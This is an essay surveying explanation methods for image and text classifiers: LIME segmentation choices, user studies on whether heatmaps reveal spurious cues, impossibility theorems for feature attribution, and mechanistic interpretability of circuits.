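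Even when a patch coincides with an object, the explanation shows which location mattered but not whether its texture, colour or outline was responsible. Hryniewska and colleagues built LIMEcraft, a tool that lets a user outline a region, then recolour, enlarge, rotate or move it and query the classifier again. They tried it on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven classes. The network classified one lesion as a mole, with a score of 54.79%. After they changed the lesion's colour, the top class became benign keratosis, with a score of 99.80%. Enlarging the lesion made melanoma the top class, and so did removing the hairs from the photograph.

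A heatmap over the lesion would have been correct but would not have shown how strongly the network's answer depended on colour. The experiment used one lesion and a network with only 64.6% accuracy. It also does not show that the network was wrong to respond to colour, a question Hryniewska and colleagues leave to dermatologists.

### Scanned documents

Grouping pixels by colour works best when objects differ in colour from their surroundings. A scanned page is mostly black marks on white, and its meaning depends on text and layout. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of regions matters for such pages. They trained a standard convolutional network (ResNet-50) on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories. They then ran LIME on invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often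 confused.

They compared nine segmentations. Two were Quickshift and SLIC. A third used only the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, and a fourth divided the page into a 4 by 4 grid. The other five combined text boxes with a grid over the rest of the page. They masked regions by turning them black.

The study used four measures. Rank correlation compares the order of the regions across repeated runs on the same page and equals 1 when the order is always the same. The surrogate fit, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the linear model explains. Insertion starts from a fully masked page and restores the regions from most to least important, while deletion starts from the full page and masks them in the same order. Both are calculated as the area under the curve of the classifier's score. A good ranking gives a high insertion score and a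 low deletion score.

| Regions | Rank correlation | Surrogate fit | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid, ignoring text | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes with 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
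| Text boxes with 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes with 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes with 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Using only text boxes gave the best insertion and deletion scores and came close to the best on the other two measures. But respecting the text did not guarantee a good explanation. With the three finest grids, repeated runs agreed less than with SLIC, and the surrogate fitted worse than with Quickshift.

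More puzzlingly, the option that treated the rest of the page as a single region had the best surrogate fit of all nine and the worst deletion score. A random ranking would score the same on insertion and deletion on average, because both curves would pass through random selections of regions. This option's insertion score was far below its deletion score, so its ranking was worse than random. A surrogate can evidently fit the masked pages fairly well and still rank the regions poorly. By the same comparison, Quickshift's ranking was almost uninformative, although its deletion score, taken alone, was the second best in the study.

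The plain grid produced the most repeatable rankings without using the text. It has only 16 regions, and Telnoff and colleagues found that agreement between runs fell as the number of regions rose. This would be expected if dividing a page into more regions makes each coefficient smaller while the sampling noise stays about the same. Telnoff and colleagues did not use the same number of regions for each method, so part of the text boxes' advantage in the rank correlations may come from there being fewer of them.

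The strongest evidence from Telnoff and colleagues concerns a shortcut in RVL-CDIP, where many pages carry identification codes specific to a category and networks learn to predict the category from the code. Earlier work they cite estimated that this affects 25 to 50% of predictions, and found that standard LIME failed to reveal it. They examined 60 pages by hand. On 15 of them, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39, and on one page it ranked 71st.

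A code is small, and SLIC tends to merge it with the blank paper around it or split it between patches. An analyst who looked only at the top patches would have missed the shortcut on two thirds of these pages. However, the comparison includes only pages where text boxes ranked the code first, so it leaves out any pages where SLIC found a code that the text boxes missed. Covering the code on each page and querying the network again would have tested both explanations directly.

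### Photographs

On photographs, patches that follow colour edges have an advantage over a grid. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) compared a 7 by 7 grid with SLIC set to 49 centres, which gave about the same number of regions. They explained the answers of three networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using more than 300 combinations of settings and nearly a billion queries. They scored the explanations by blanking out pixels in order of importance and subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, in percentage points.

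With one value per patch, LIME scored 15.0 on the grid and 17.4 on SLIC. SLIC also raised the scores of three other methods of calculating importance, including Kernel SHAP, by 2.2 to 2.9 points. For a given segmentation, the four methods differed by at most 1.2 points. If a researcher compares LIME with SHAP using each method's default patches, any difference in scores may therefore come from the patches rather than the calculations.

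SLIC's advantage shrinks to between 1.0 and 1.6 points under Pihlgren and Främling's other scheme, which fades the mask at the edges of each patch and gives every pixel a blend of the values of nearby patches. That is about the same as the spread between the four calculations. The number of queries mattered far more than the choice of segmentation or calculation. With random masks, LIME averaged 6.8 points from 50 masked pictures and 24.1 from 400. Pihlgren and Främling also caution that nobody knows whether such scores reflect how useful an explanation is to people.

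A more ambitious remedy is to use patches that match whole objects. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) replaced LIME's segmentation with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network from Meta that outlines objects. Their method, DSEG-LIME, discards segments smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, where the segment for a car contains the segments for its doors and windows. It assigns any uncovered pixels to the nearest segment and runs LIME on the top level of the tree. A user who wants more detail can split the most important segments into their parts and run LIME again.

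Knab and colleagues tested this on 100 pictures with EfficientNetB4, a convolutional network, after adjusting the older algorithms to produce similar numbers of patches. Hiding the highlighted patches changed the network's prediction on 72 pictures with SAM's segments, 39 with SLIC's and 33 with Quickshift's. Keeping only the highlighted patches preserved the prediction on 77 pictures with SAM's segments and 79 with those from Watershed, another older algorithm. When they removed patches one at a time until the prediction changed, plain LIME scored worse with SAM's segments than with SLIC's (1.12 against 0.81, where lower is better), but three modified versions of LIME scored better with SAM's.

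Some of the 72 may be due to size, because SAM's highlighted segments covered somewhat more of the picture than SLIC's or Quickshift's, and hiding a larger area is more likely to change the answer. When Knab and colleagues split the important segments into parts, SAM's lead over SLIC on this test shrank to 45 against 39, and SLIC did better at preserving the answer, 74 against 63. This suggests that much of the original benefit came from treating the whole object as one patch.

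Knab and colleagues asked 87 participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each of five explanations of 20 pictures explained the predicted class. Explanations using SAM's segments averaged 4.16, compared with 3.01 for SLIC's and 1.99 for Quickshift's. In the LIMEcraft study, 20 users preferred the hand-drawn regions to LIME's automatic ones. These ratings measure plausibility, and Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not reflect the model's logic.

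Object segments also don't show which property of an object the classifier used. Knab and colleagues explained a picture of a horse–zebra cross that the network labelled "zebra". The first pass highlighted the entire animal and the second picked out some striped parts, but the viewer still has to work out that stripes may be the property that mattered. SAM sometimes finds no objects. It treated a photograph of a hermit crab on sand as one segment, so LIME had nothing to compare, whereas SLIC divided the picture into usable pieces.

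### Better segments and the analyst's idea of what matters

A defender of LIME can reply that most of these faults come from Quickshift and SLIC. Sokol and Flach report that segments based on meaning, or drawn by the user, usually give better results. The identification codes support this reply. The text-recognition software boxed invoice totals, codes and all other text in the same way, so choosing text as the unit did not prejudge which text mattered.

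An explanation that uses only text boxes, however, leaves out everything else. If a network relies on a dark line at the edge of the scan, the explanation cannot include that line, because it belongs to no region. DSEG-LIME's size limit can also exclude relevant details. A logo of 20 by 20 pixels covers only 400 pixels, so the method would discard it as a segment and add its area to a neighbour. Such small marks are a concern for anyone checking for shortcuts, because nobody would think to outline them as objects.

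Hand-drawn regions are the riskiest because people outline what they expect to matter. Hryniewska and colleagues concede that someone who fails to notice a lesion will not mark it. LIMEcraft partly compensates by automatically dividing the rest of the picture into patches. An unmarked lesion still falls inside some patch, but that patch may also include healthy skin.

The objection is therefore sound, but it applies to every segmentation. Quickshift produces regions of fairly even colour, which also relies on an assumption about what belongs together, and that assumption was a bad one on scanned pages. Some researchers instead derive the segments from the network's activations, which requires white-box access. With only black-box access, an analyst can cover the whole picture with regions and repeat the explanation with a different segmentation. If a region's importance changes sharply, she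 can hide that region and query the classifier again.

No choice of superpixel boundaries would help with the sepia photograph. The analyst has to change the colour of the whole picture instead and see whether the "retro" score falls. This experiment also needs only black-box access, and anyone looking at the two pictures can understand the result.

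## The argument for explaining in terms people can see

The case for region explanations starts with the people who will use them. Ribeiro and colleagues had two decisions in mind: whether to act on a single prediction, such as a diagnosis, and whether to put a model to work at all. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Explanations are for people who must decide whether to trust a model or how to repair it.
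2. These people can check a reason only if it concerns something they can perceive and know about.
3. The features inside a modern network are not of that kind.
4. So an explanation needs its own vocabulary, separate from the network's features.

Accuracy alone is not enough to make either decision, because engineers usually measure it on data from the same source as the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which patient ID numbers correlated strongly with the outcome to be predicted. A model that used the ID numbers could pass the usual test and then fail on new patients. Anyone who saw "patient ID" in a list of reasons for a prediction would know that something was wrong.

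Such a list is useful only to a reader who knows what its items mean. In another of their examples, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can accept or reject those reasons because she knows how flu usually looks, but she couldn't do anything with the fact that the 212th number in some layer was high.

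The premise about the network's features had the least support in 2016. Ribeiro and colleagues point to word embeddings, the long lists of numbers that many text models use to represent words. Nobody can learn much from one of those numbers by itself. For images, the LIME paper only contrasts superpixels with raw pixel values. The companion paper includes deep network features among the things people cannot interpret, but does not test this. People could interpret a neuron that responds to dog snouts, so the premise depends on how common such neurons are.

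The conclusion is also weaker than the disputed claim, because it requires only that an explanation use terms people understand, and those terms need not refer to parts of the picture.

### Practical advantages

In the companion paper, Ribeiro and colleagues add practical reasons. They were arguing against restricting engineers to inherently interpretable models, such as short decision trees, but most of their reasons also count against internal explanations.

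A method that needs only inputs and outputs works for any model, so a team can choose the most accurate model available. Users who have learned to read one kind of explanation can keep using it after the team replaces the model. The team would have to redo an explanation based on a network's neurons, because the new network has different neurons. The shared format also lets a team compare a candidate with the model it already uses, even if one is a neural network and the other a forest of decision trees. The team can also adapt the explanation to its readers without changing the model. Readers differ widely in how much detail they will accept. The companion paper cites one case in which 41 rules were considered overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050.

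Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the comparison of models with two classifiers that judge the sentence "This is not bad." One is a simple model that gives each word a fixed weight, and the other is a neural network that represents the whole sentence as a list of numbers. LIME explains both with a bar chart of the same words. In the network's chart, "not" and "bad" both get positive weights, because only the combination makes the sentence positive. A reader can easily compare the two charts but cannot tell from the network's that the words work only together. The bicycle detector that needs both wheels had the same problem.

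Ribeiro and colleagues concede that law or ethics may require an exact explanation, which a surrogate model cannot give. They also concede that explanations of different predictions may seem to contradict one another, since a flexible model can use the same feature differently depending on what else is present.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model by showing their snow-based wolf classifier to 27 graduate students, who had each taken at least one machine learning course. The students first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw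 the same photographs with LIME's highlighted patches and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

Among the 27 students, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. Only two students did not mention snow the second time, so between 13 and 15 must have mentioned it for the first time. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, but a shift of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

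The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Every student looked at the same ten photographs twice, and some might have noticed the snow the second time without any help. Being asked the same questions again could also have made them suspect that something was wrong. A second group, looking twice at the photographs without highlighted patches, would have shown how much of the change came from the explanations.

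The students also never saw a sound classifier. Their trust would have fallen even if heatmaps made people distrust every model, so the experiment cannot show whether the students judged the classifier better or became more suspicious of models in general.

Finally, the flaw was easy to find. Ribeiro and colleagues had planted it, it covered much of the picture, and people know that snow is not part of a wolf. Before seeing any explanations, 12 students had named it and 17 did not trust the classifier. The result is some evidence that region explanations help people find a conspicuous flaw. Separate experiments would be needed to test whether they also help with flaws that are faint, unfamiliar or spread across the whole picture.

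### The newsgroup classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on text, where words take the place of superpixels. They trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, using 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups. It classified 94.0% of the test posts correctly. But LIME's explanations featured words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

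To test the classifier on new text, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. For comparison, they also trained a second classifier after removing by hand many of the words that would not generalize to other texts.

| Classifier | Held-back posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little about religion. Anyone who chose between the two classifiers by test accuracy would have chosen the wrong one.

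Ribeiro and colleagues then hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. These workers knew the basics about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw explanations of both classifiers for six posts, with at most six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The 100 workers in each version of the experiment were good at finding the better classifier. They did best with LIME, but they also did well with a simpler procedure that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The result is therefore better evidence for showing people words than for LIME in particular.

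Other workers repaired the original classifier. Ten people each looked at ten posts, each with ten highlighted words, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier once for each person without those words, showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people, and repeated this step, ending with 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although none of the workers knew those pages existed. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work. In the more successful version, the workers removed about 200 words, 174 of which were picked by at least half of the workers.

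This is stronger evidence than the husky experiment because the outcome is a classifier's accuracy on new data instead of a student's opinion, and because nobody had planted the flaw. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had published classifiers with the same fault without noticing it.

But the newsgroup experiments do not test the claim that an explanation needs its own vocabulary, because this classifier's features were words, so the workers were reading and deleting the model's own features. That would be much harder with photographs, because a snowy superpixel in one photograph has no exact counterpart in the next, whereas a single deletion removes the word "Posting" from every message.

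### Whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) used control groups, which the husky experiment lacked. They measured how well a person understood a classifier by how well she could predict its answers on new pictures. They recruited 1,150 people through Mechanical Turk and, after excluding careless participants, had about 240 for each of three tasks.

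In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers on seven new ones. One group studied only the pictures and answers. Six other groups also saw heatmaps, each from a different method. Colin and colleagues gave a control group heatmaps of whatever stands out to the eye in each picture, computed without the classifier, in case any heatmap at all made people pay more attention. Participants saw no heatmaps while making predictions, so they couldn't get the answer from the explanation.

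The first task repeated the husky experiment with a similarly biased classifier. Half of the answers people saw were wrong, so knowing the animals did not help. By the last round, people who had seen no heatmaps predicted 62.9% of the classifier's answers. People predicted 84.1% with Grad-CAM, 78.1% with occlusion maps, and 78.0% with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. Over the whole task, all three methods were significantly better than no explanation, while the control group did slightly worse than people without heatmaps. This largely answers the worry about a second look. Colin and colleagues did not test LIME, but occlusion also works by covering patches and reading the scores.

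The other two tasks were harder. One used leaves from two plant families that can't be told apart by shape alone. The other used kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard network often confuses, and again half the answers shown were wrong. The scores below compare the accuracy of people who saw heatmaps with that of people who didn't, over all three rounds, so a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

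| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

On the leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no explanation. No method helped on the foxes. The methods that did best on the huskies had the lowest fox scores, though the differences among the fox scores were not statistically significant.

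The leaf task complicates the premise that people can check only reasons they know about. The participants were not botanists, yet heatmaps helped them learn the classifier's rule. People seem to need only to see the relevant parts to predict what a classifier will do. The participants would still have needed a botanist's help to judge whether the rule was sensible, because that requires knowledge of the subject.

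The fox task is more damaging, because people could see the highlighted regions but learned nothing useful from them. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows people where to look but not what to look for. If it highlights the ears, the viewer still does not know whether the network responds to their pointed tips or their broad base. The same problem arose with the lesion whose diagnosis changed with its colour. Colin and colleagues tested their explanation by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps were less useful when the regions were more similar. With only three tasks, it is hard to separate the effect of this similarity from the other differences between the fox, leaf and husky tasks.

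They also checked whether unfaithful heatmaps were to blame, using the deletion score to measure faithfulness. The score did not predict which methods helped people, and if anything, methods that scored as more faithful helped slightly less. This is a reason for caution about the insertion and deletion scores that researchers use to compare segmentations.

Fel (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, later concluded that these methods can find biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones. Fel pursues two possible remedies: training networks to use the same parts of a picture as people do, and explaining what a network detects in a picture as well as where.

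### Looking for a flaw that nobody has mentioned

Colin and colleagues did not tell people about the snow, but the photographs contained it. An engineer checking a real model may not know what to look for and may have no picture containing the cue the model relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer given an arthritis detector that relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-rays. They wanted to know whether explanations would help her discover this.

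They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, adding an artificial cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to one class. They called a network flawed if adding the cue to a new picture switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then made heatmaps with four gradient-based methods, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and compared the heatmaps with a visual similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

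When a hand X-ray contained the tag and the network relied on it, the heatmaps resembled a map of the tag alone, with similarity scores between 0.65 and 0.81. But heatmaps from sound networks, which ignored the tag, also resembled that map, with scores between 0.46 and 0.61. On the dog photographs, heatmaps from the sound networks scored between 0.73 and 0.81, nearly the same as those from the flawed ones. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not conclude that the network used it. When the cue was a blurred background, none of the four methods revealed it reliably.

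Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants looked at dog-breed classifiers and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each one for use. The researchers warned one group about possible misleading cues and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings for SmoothGrad and for no explanation:

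| | Sound classifier | Flawed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, no warning | 4 | 3 |
| No explanation, no warning | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, warning | 4 | 3 |
| No explanation, warning | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had not been warned, because a median of 3 is not a rejection. The results can also be read less harshly, since without a warning SmoothGrad lowered the rating of the flawed classifier by a point, a statistically significant effect, and left the sound one at 4. With a warning, the medians for SmoothGrad were again 4 and 3, but its effect on the rating of the flawed classifier was not statistically significant. Only a concept-based method brought the median for the flawed classifier down to 2, and only after a warning. Differences of a single point are weak evidence, though, because warned participants who saw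 no explanation rated the flawed classifier above the sound one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to measure whether an explanation method can reveal an unknown cue and argues that some methods may be effective. Adebayo and colleagues still recommend heatmaps for confirming a user's existing suspicion about a visible cue, provided the user has a picture that contains the cue.

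### What one can infer from attribution scores

People may fail in such studies because they misread good explanations. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by asking what even a perfect reader could infer from the scores a method gives to parts of the input. They consider whether increasing a feature slightly would raise the output, and whether changing it slightly would affect the output at all. An applicant refused a loan might ask the first question about her credit score, and a hospital might ask the second about a watermark on an X-ray.

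Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its average output over a set of baseline inputs $X$, such as a black image:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

A method is linear, in the sense used here, if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, it gives each feature $j$ the same score it would give if $f_j$ were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

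For a model of this additive kind, the two properties together fix the score completely:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - E[f_j(X_j)]$$

The score depends on what $f_j$ does at the input and at the baseline. It does not depend on what $f_j$ does just beside the input, which is what the user wants to know. Suppose that a pixel in a watermark has brightness 0.8, that the baseline is black, and that four classifiers respond to the pixel as follows:

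| Classifier | Output at 0 (black) | At 0.7 | At 0.8 (the picture) | At 0.9 | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Classifier A ignores the pixel. Making the pixel slightly brighter raises classifier B's output and lowers classifier C's, yet the pixel gets a score of zero in all three. In classifier D, the pixel gets a score of 0.4, although small changes to it don't affect the output. A user who assumes that a zero means the classifier ignores the pixel, or that a positive score means a brighter pixel would raise the output, will sometimes be wrong.

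The theorem generalises the example. Take any two ways in which a model might behave near $x$, and any rule for deciding between them from the attribution scores. Let the specificity be the lowest probability, over all models that behave in the first way, that the rule decides correctly, and let the sensitivity be the same for the second way. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

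A coin flip achieves 1/2 for each, so no rule beats guessing. The theorem assumes that some baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. It also assumes that the possible models include some that behave as described near $x$ and in simple, piecewise linear ways elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can behave this way.

This describes the worst case, and real training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study averages. For the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve, they prove that under suitable baselines the sign of the score disagrees with the slope at $x = 1$ at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain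 gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on the images.

The theorem does not cover LIME, which Bilodeau and colleagues list among the methods that lack the two properties. LIME fails completeness on the shape detector, for example, because the coefficients for a shape spread over four patches add up to only 1/2, even though the score falls from 1 to 0 when the shape disappears.

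Their image experiment is also inconclusive about LIME, because it used no superpixels. They added random noise to individual pixels and fitted a linear model to 100 noisy copies of each image. A handwritten digit in one of their datasets has 784 pixels, so the linear model had far more coefficients than data points and was likely to give poor results.

The idea behind the proof still reveals a limitation of LIME. Two classifiers that agree on every masked picture get the same explanation, yet they can respond in opposite ways when someone brightens a patch slightly, as B and C do. A user can therefore take a LIME coefficient as evidence about what happens when patches disappear, but not about what happens when they change slightly.

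### Replies on behalf of region explanations

A defender can accept the fox result and still hold that explanations should use terms people can perceive, because pointed ears are as visible as a patch of fur. The heatmap failed because it can't represent pointedness. A user could test whether pointedness matters by altering the ears and querying the network again, as Hryniewska and colleagues did with the lesion. Explanations could then include more than superpixels while still using features that are just as easy to see.

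Bilodeau and colleagues recommend much the same thing. Since their questions are about the model's output near $x$, the reliable way to answer them is to change the input and look at the output. They prove that this works when the output cannot change too abruptly. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the output can change, and suppose the user wants to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$ of the input. With $n$ random queries, the test never raises a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with probability at least

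$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For an effect of 0.01 within a distance of 0.05, and with $L = 1$, the bracket is 0.6, so five queries find the effect with probability 0.92. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten pixels of a watermark. But the test needs only black-box access, and its result is expressed in terms of the input. The theorems therefore count against summarising a model in one score per feature, but not against explaining it in terms of the input.

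Grouping pixels reduces the computation an explanation needs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers some theoretical support for grouping. It proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions if the features are correlated, and it gives a positive result for scores given to groups. However, its networks learn their groups during training, while LIME takes its groups from a segmentation algorithm that uses no information about the network.

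The defender can reply to Adebayo and colleagues that they tested gradient heatmaps and that masking should avoid the false alarms. If a network ignores the hospital tag, covering the tag does not change the score, and a patch that contains only the tag gets a coefficient near zero. This assumes that the covering itself does not confuse the network. Masking does not help with the blurred background, because no patch contains only the blur.

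Masking also can't show that a network responds to tags if none of the engineer's pictures has one. A region explanation can only point to parts of the picture it explains, so she would have to guess that tags might matter and paste one in. With white-box access, she can also examine the network itself, which must contain whatever detects tags if it responds to them, even while it is classifying a picture without one.

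## The argument for explaining through the network's internals

An engineer who opens a network to look for a tag detector wants to know what the network computes and how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer that by reconstructing a trained network's algorithm from its internal parts. Their argument against relying on region explanations has three premises and a conclusion:

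1. To explain a decision is to say what produced it.
2. The network's internal features produced it.
3. A map of regions shows where the evidence lay, but not what the network detected there or how it combined what it detected.
4. So the map is at best part of an explanation, and it cannot tell an engineer what to change.

The idea that explaining something means saying what produced it comes from the philosophy of science. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, takes it from the new mechanism, a school that aims at "explaining why by explaining how". A biologist explains the heartbeat by describing the heart's parts, what each does and how they work together. Rabiza would explain a network the same way. Researchers break its task into smaller tasks (decomposition), find the part of the network that performs each one (localisation), and sometimes rebuild the system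 from what they have learned (recomposition).

Not all philosophers accept this account of explanation. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues list rival views on which an explanation can describe the constraints on a system, or place the system in a class whose members all behave alike, without describing causes. They also advise researchers to specify what they want to explain, because two scientists with different questions can disagree about a model and both be right.

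The premise about internal features is true but incomplete, because the pixels also produced the decision. Snow in the photograph set off the activations that led to "wolf", and removing the snow changes the answer, as disabling the neurons would. The argument therefore shows at most that region explanations leave out the steps between the pixels and the decision, not that they are false.

### A circuit that detects curves

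*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) sets out a research programme for finding the steps in a network's computation. It makes three claims: networks contain meaningful features, interpretable circuits connect these features, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. If the last claim, called universality, is true, it would weaken one practical objection to internal explanations, because a team that replaces its model would not have to redo them all.

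The group's most detailed example is a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes how the researchers found it. For each neuron in the first five convolutional layers, they synthesised an image that excites the neuron as strongly as possible. They used these images to sort the neurons into families, such as detectors of colour contrast, lines or curves. They then traced the curve neurons' connections back towards the pixels. Filters that respond to edges at particular angles feed into rough line detectors, which feed into detectors of lines and early curves, which in turn combine into curve detectors.

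A neuron that seems to detect curves might really respond only to a few curved objects. The researchers checked this with artificial curves, and the neurons responded regardless of the curve's colour or whether the shape was filled in. One of them then set the weights of an empty network by hand, following the description of the circuit. This copy and the original responded very similarly to the same pictures. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, because the copy would probably have behaved differently if the description had been wrong.

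A heatmap could not have guided that reconstruction, because a bright patch over the rim of a wheel could come from a detector of edges, curves or wheels.

But the curve circuit is also an incomplete explanation of a decision, because it explains how InceptionV1 detects curves, not why it gives a photograph a particular label. To explain the label "electric guitar", a researcher would have to trace the effect of the curve detectors through all the later layers to the final score.

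Explaining the whole network this way would take a great deal of work, since the curve circuit alone involves about 50,000 of its several million parameters. Kästner and Crook agree that nobody could examine a large model one parameter at a time, but they argue that the same patterns recur, so one description can cover a family of neurons that detect the same curve at different angles. Researchers can also invent new concepts where the existing ones don't fit, as biologists have done.

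Single neurons are often poor units of explanation because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Rabiza describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic dealt with this in a small language model. They redescribed a layer of 512 neurons as more than 4,000 features, each a weighted combination of neurons. A person who rated neurons and features without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret. But Rabiza concedes that mechanistic explanations take some technical skill to understand, and that end users may need a simplified version. The doctor in Ribeiro and colleagues' flu example is one such user.

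### Predicting failures and repairing them

Kästner and Crook want internal explanations mainly because these explanations help people predict and control what a network will do. Testing can cover only a tiny part of the input space. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits.

Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. Researchers found that sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this. A heatmap would highlight the label but not explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Inside the network, researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and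 to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand.

As with the hospital tag, someone with only black-box access would have had to guess that labels might matter. An engineer who examines the neurons can find the weakness and think of other inputs to test, such as handwritten words or words on a shop sign. She would still have to run those tests to find out how often the network fails.

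An engineer can use a region map to decide what to change, despite the claim that she cannot. If LIME highlights the snow behind every wolf, she can collect photographs of wolves on grass and huskies on snow and retrain the classifier. The people who deleted words from the newsgroup classifier made a similar repair. However, the map does not show which weights to change. With white-box access, she could look for the feature that detects snow and try switching it off without retraining.

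Kästner and Crook would keep methods like LIME. They think LIME may be adequate when someone only has to choose between two classifiers, and that the extra effort of studying a network's mechanism may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

### Two networks that compute the same function

The disagreement becomes clearer when two networks give the same answers for different internal reasons. Suppose each network looks at a photograph of a car at night and returns the brightness of the brighter headlight. Let $a$ be the brightness of the left lamp and $b$ that of the right lamp. The networks compute

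$$N_1(a, b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a), \qquad N_2(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Both formulas give the larger of $a$ and $b$, whatever the two values are.

In a photograph with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.3$, the hidden unit of $N_1$ outputs 0, and the score of 0.8 comes straight from the left lamp. The hidden unit of $N_2$ outputs 0.5, which the network adds to the right lamp's 0.3.

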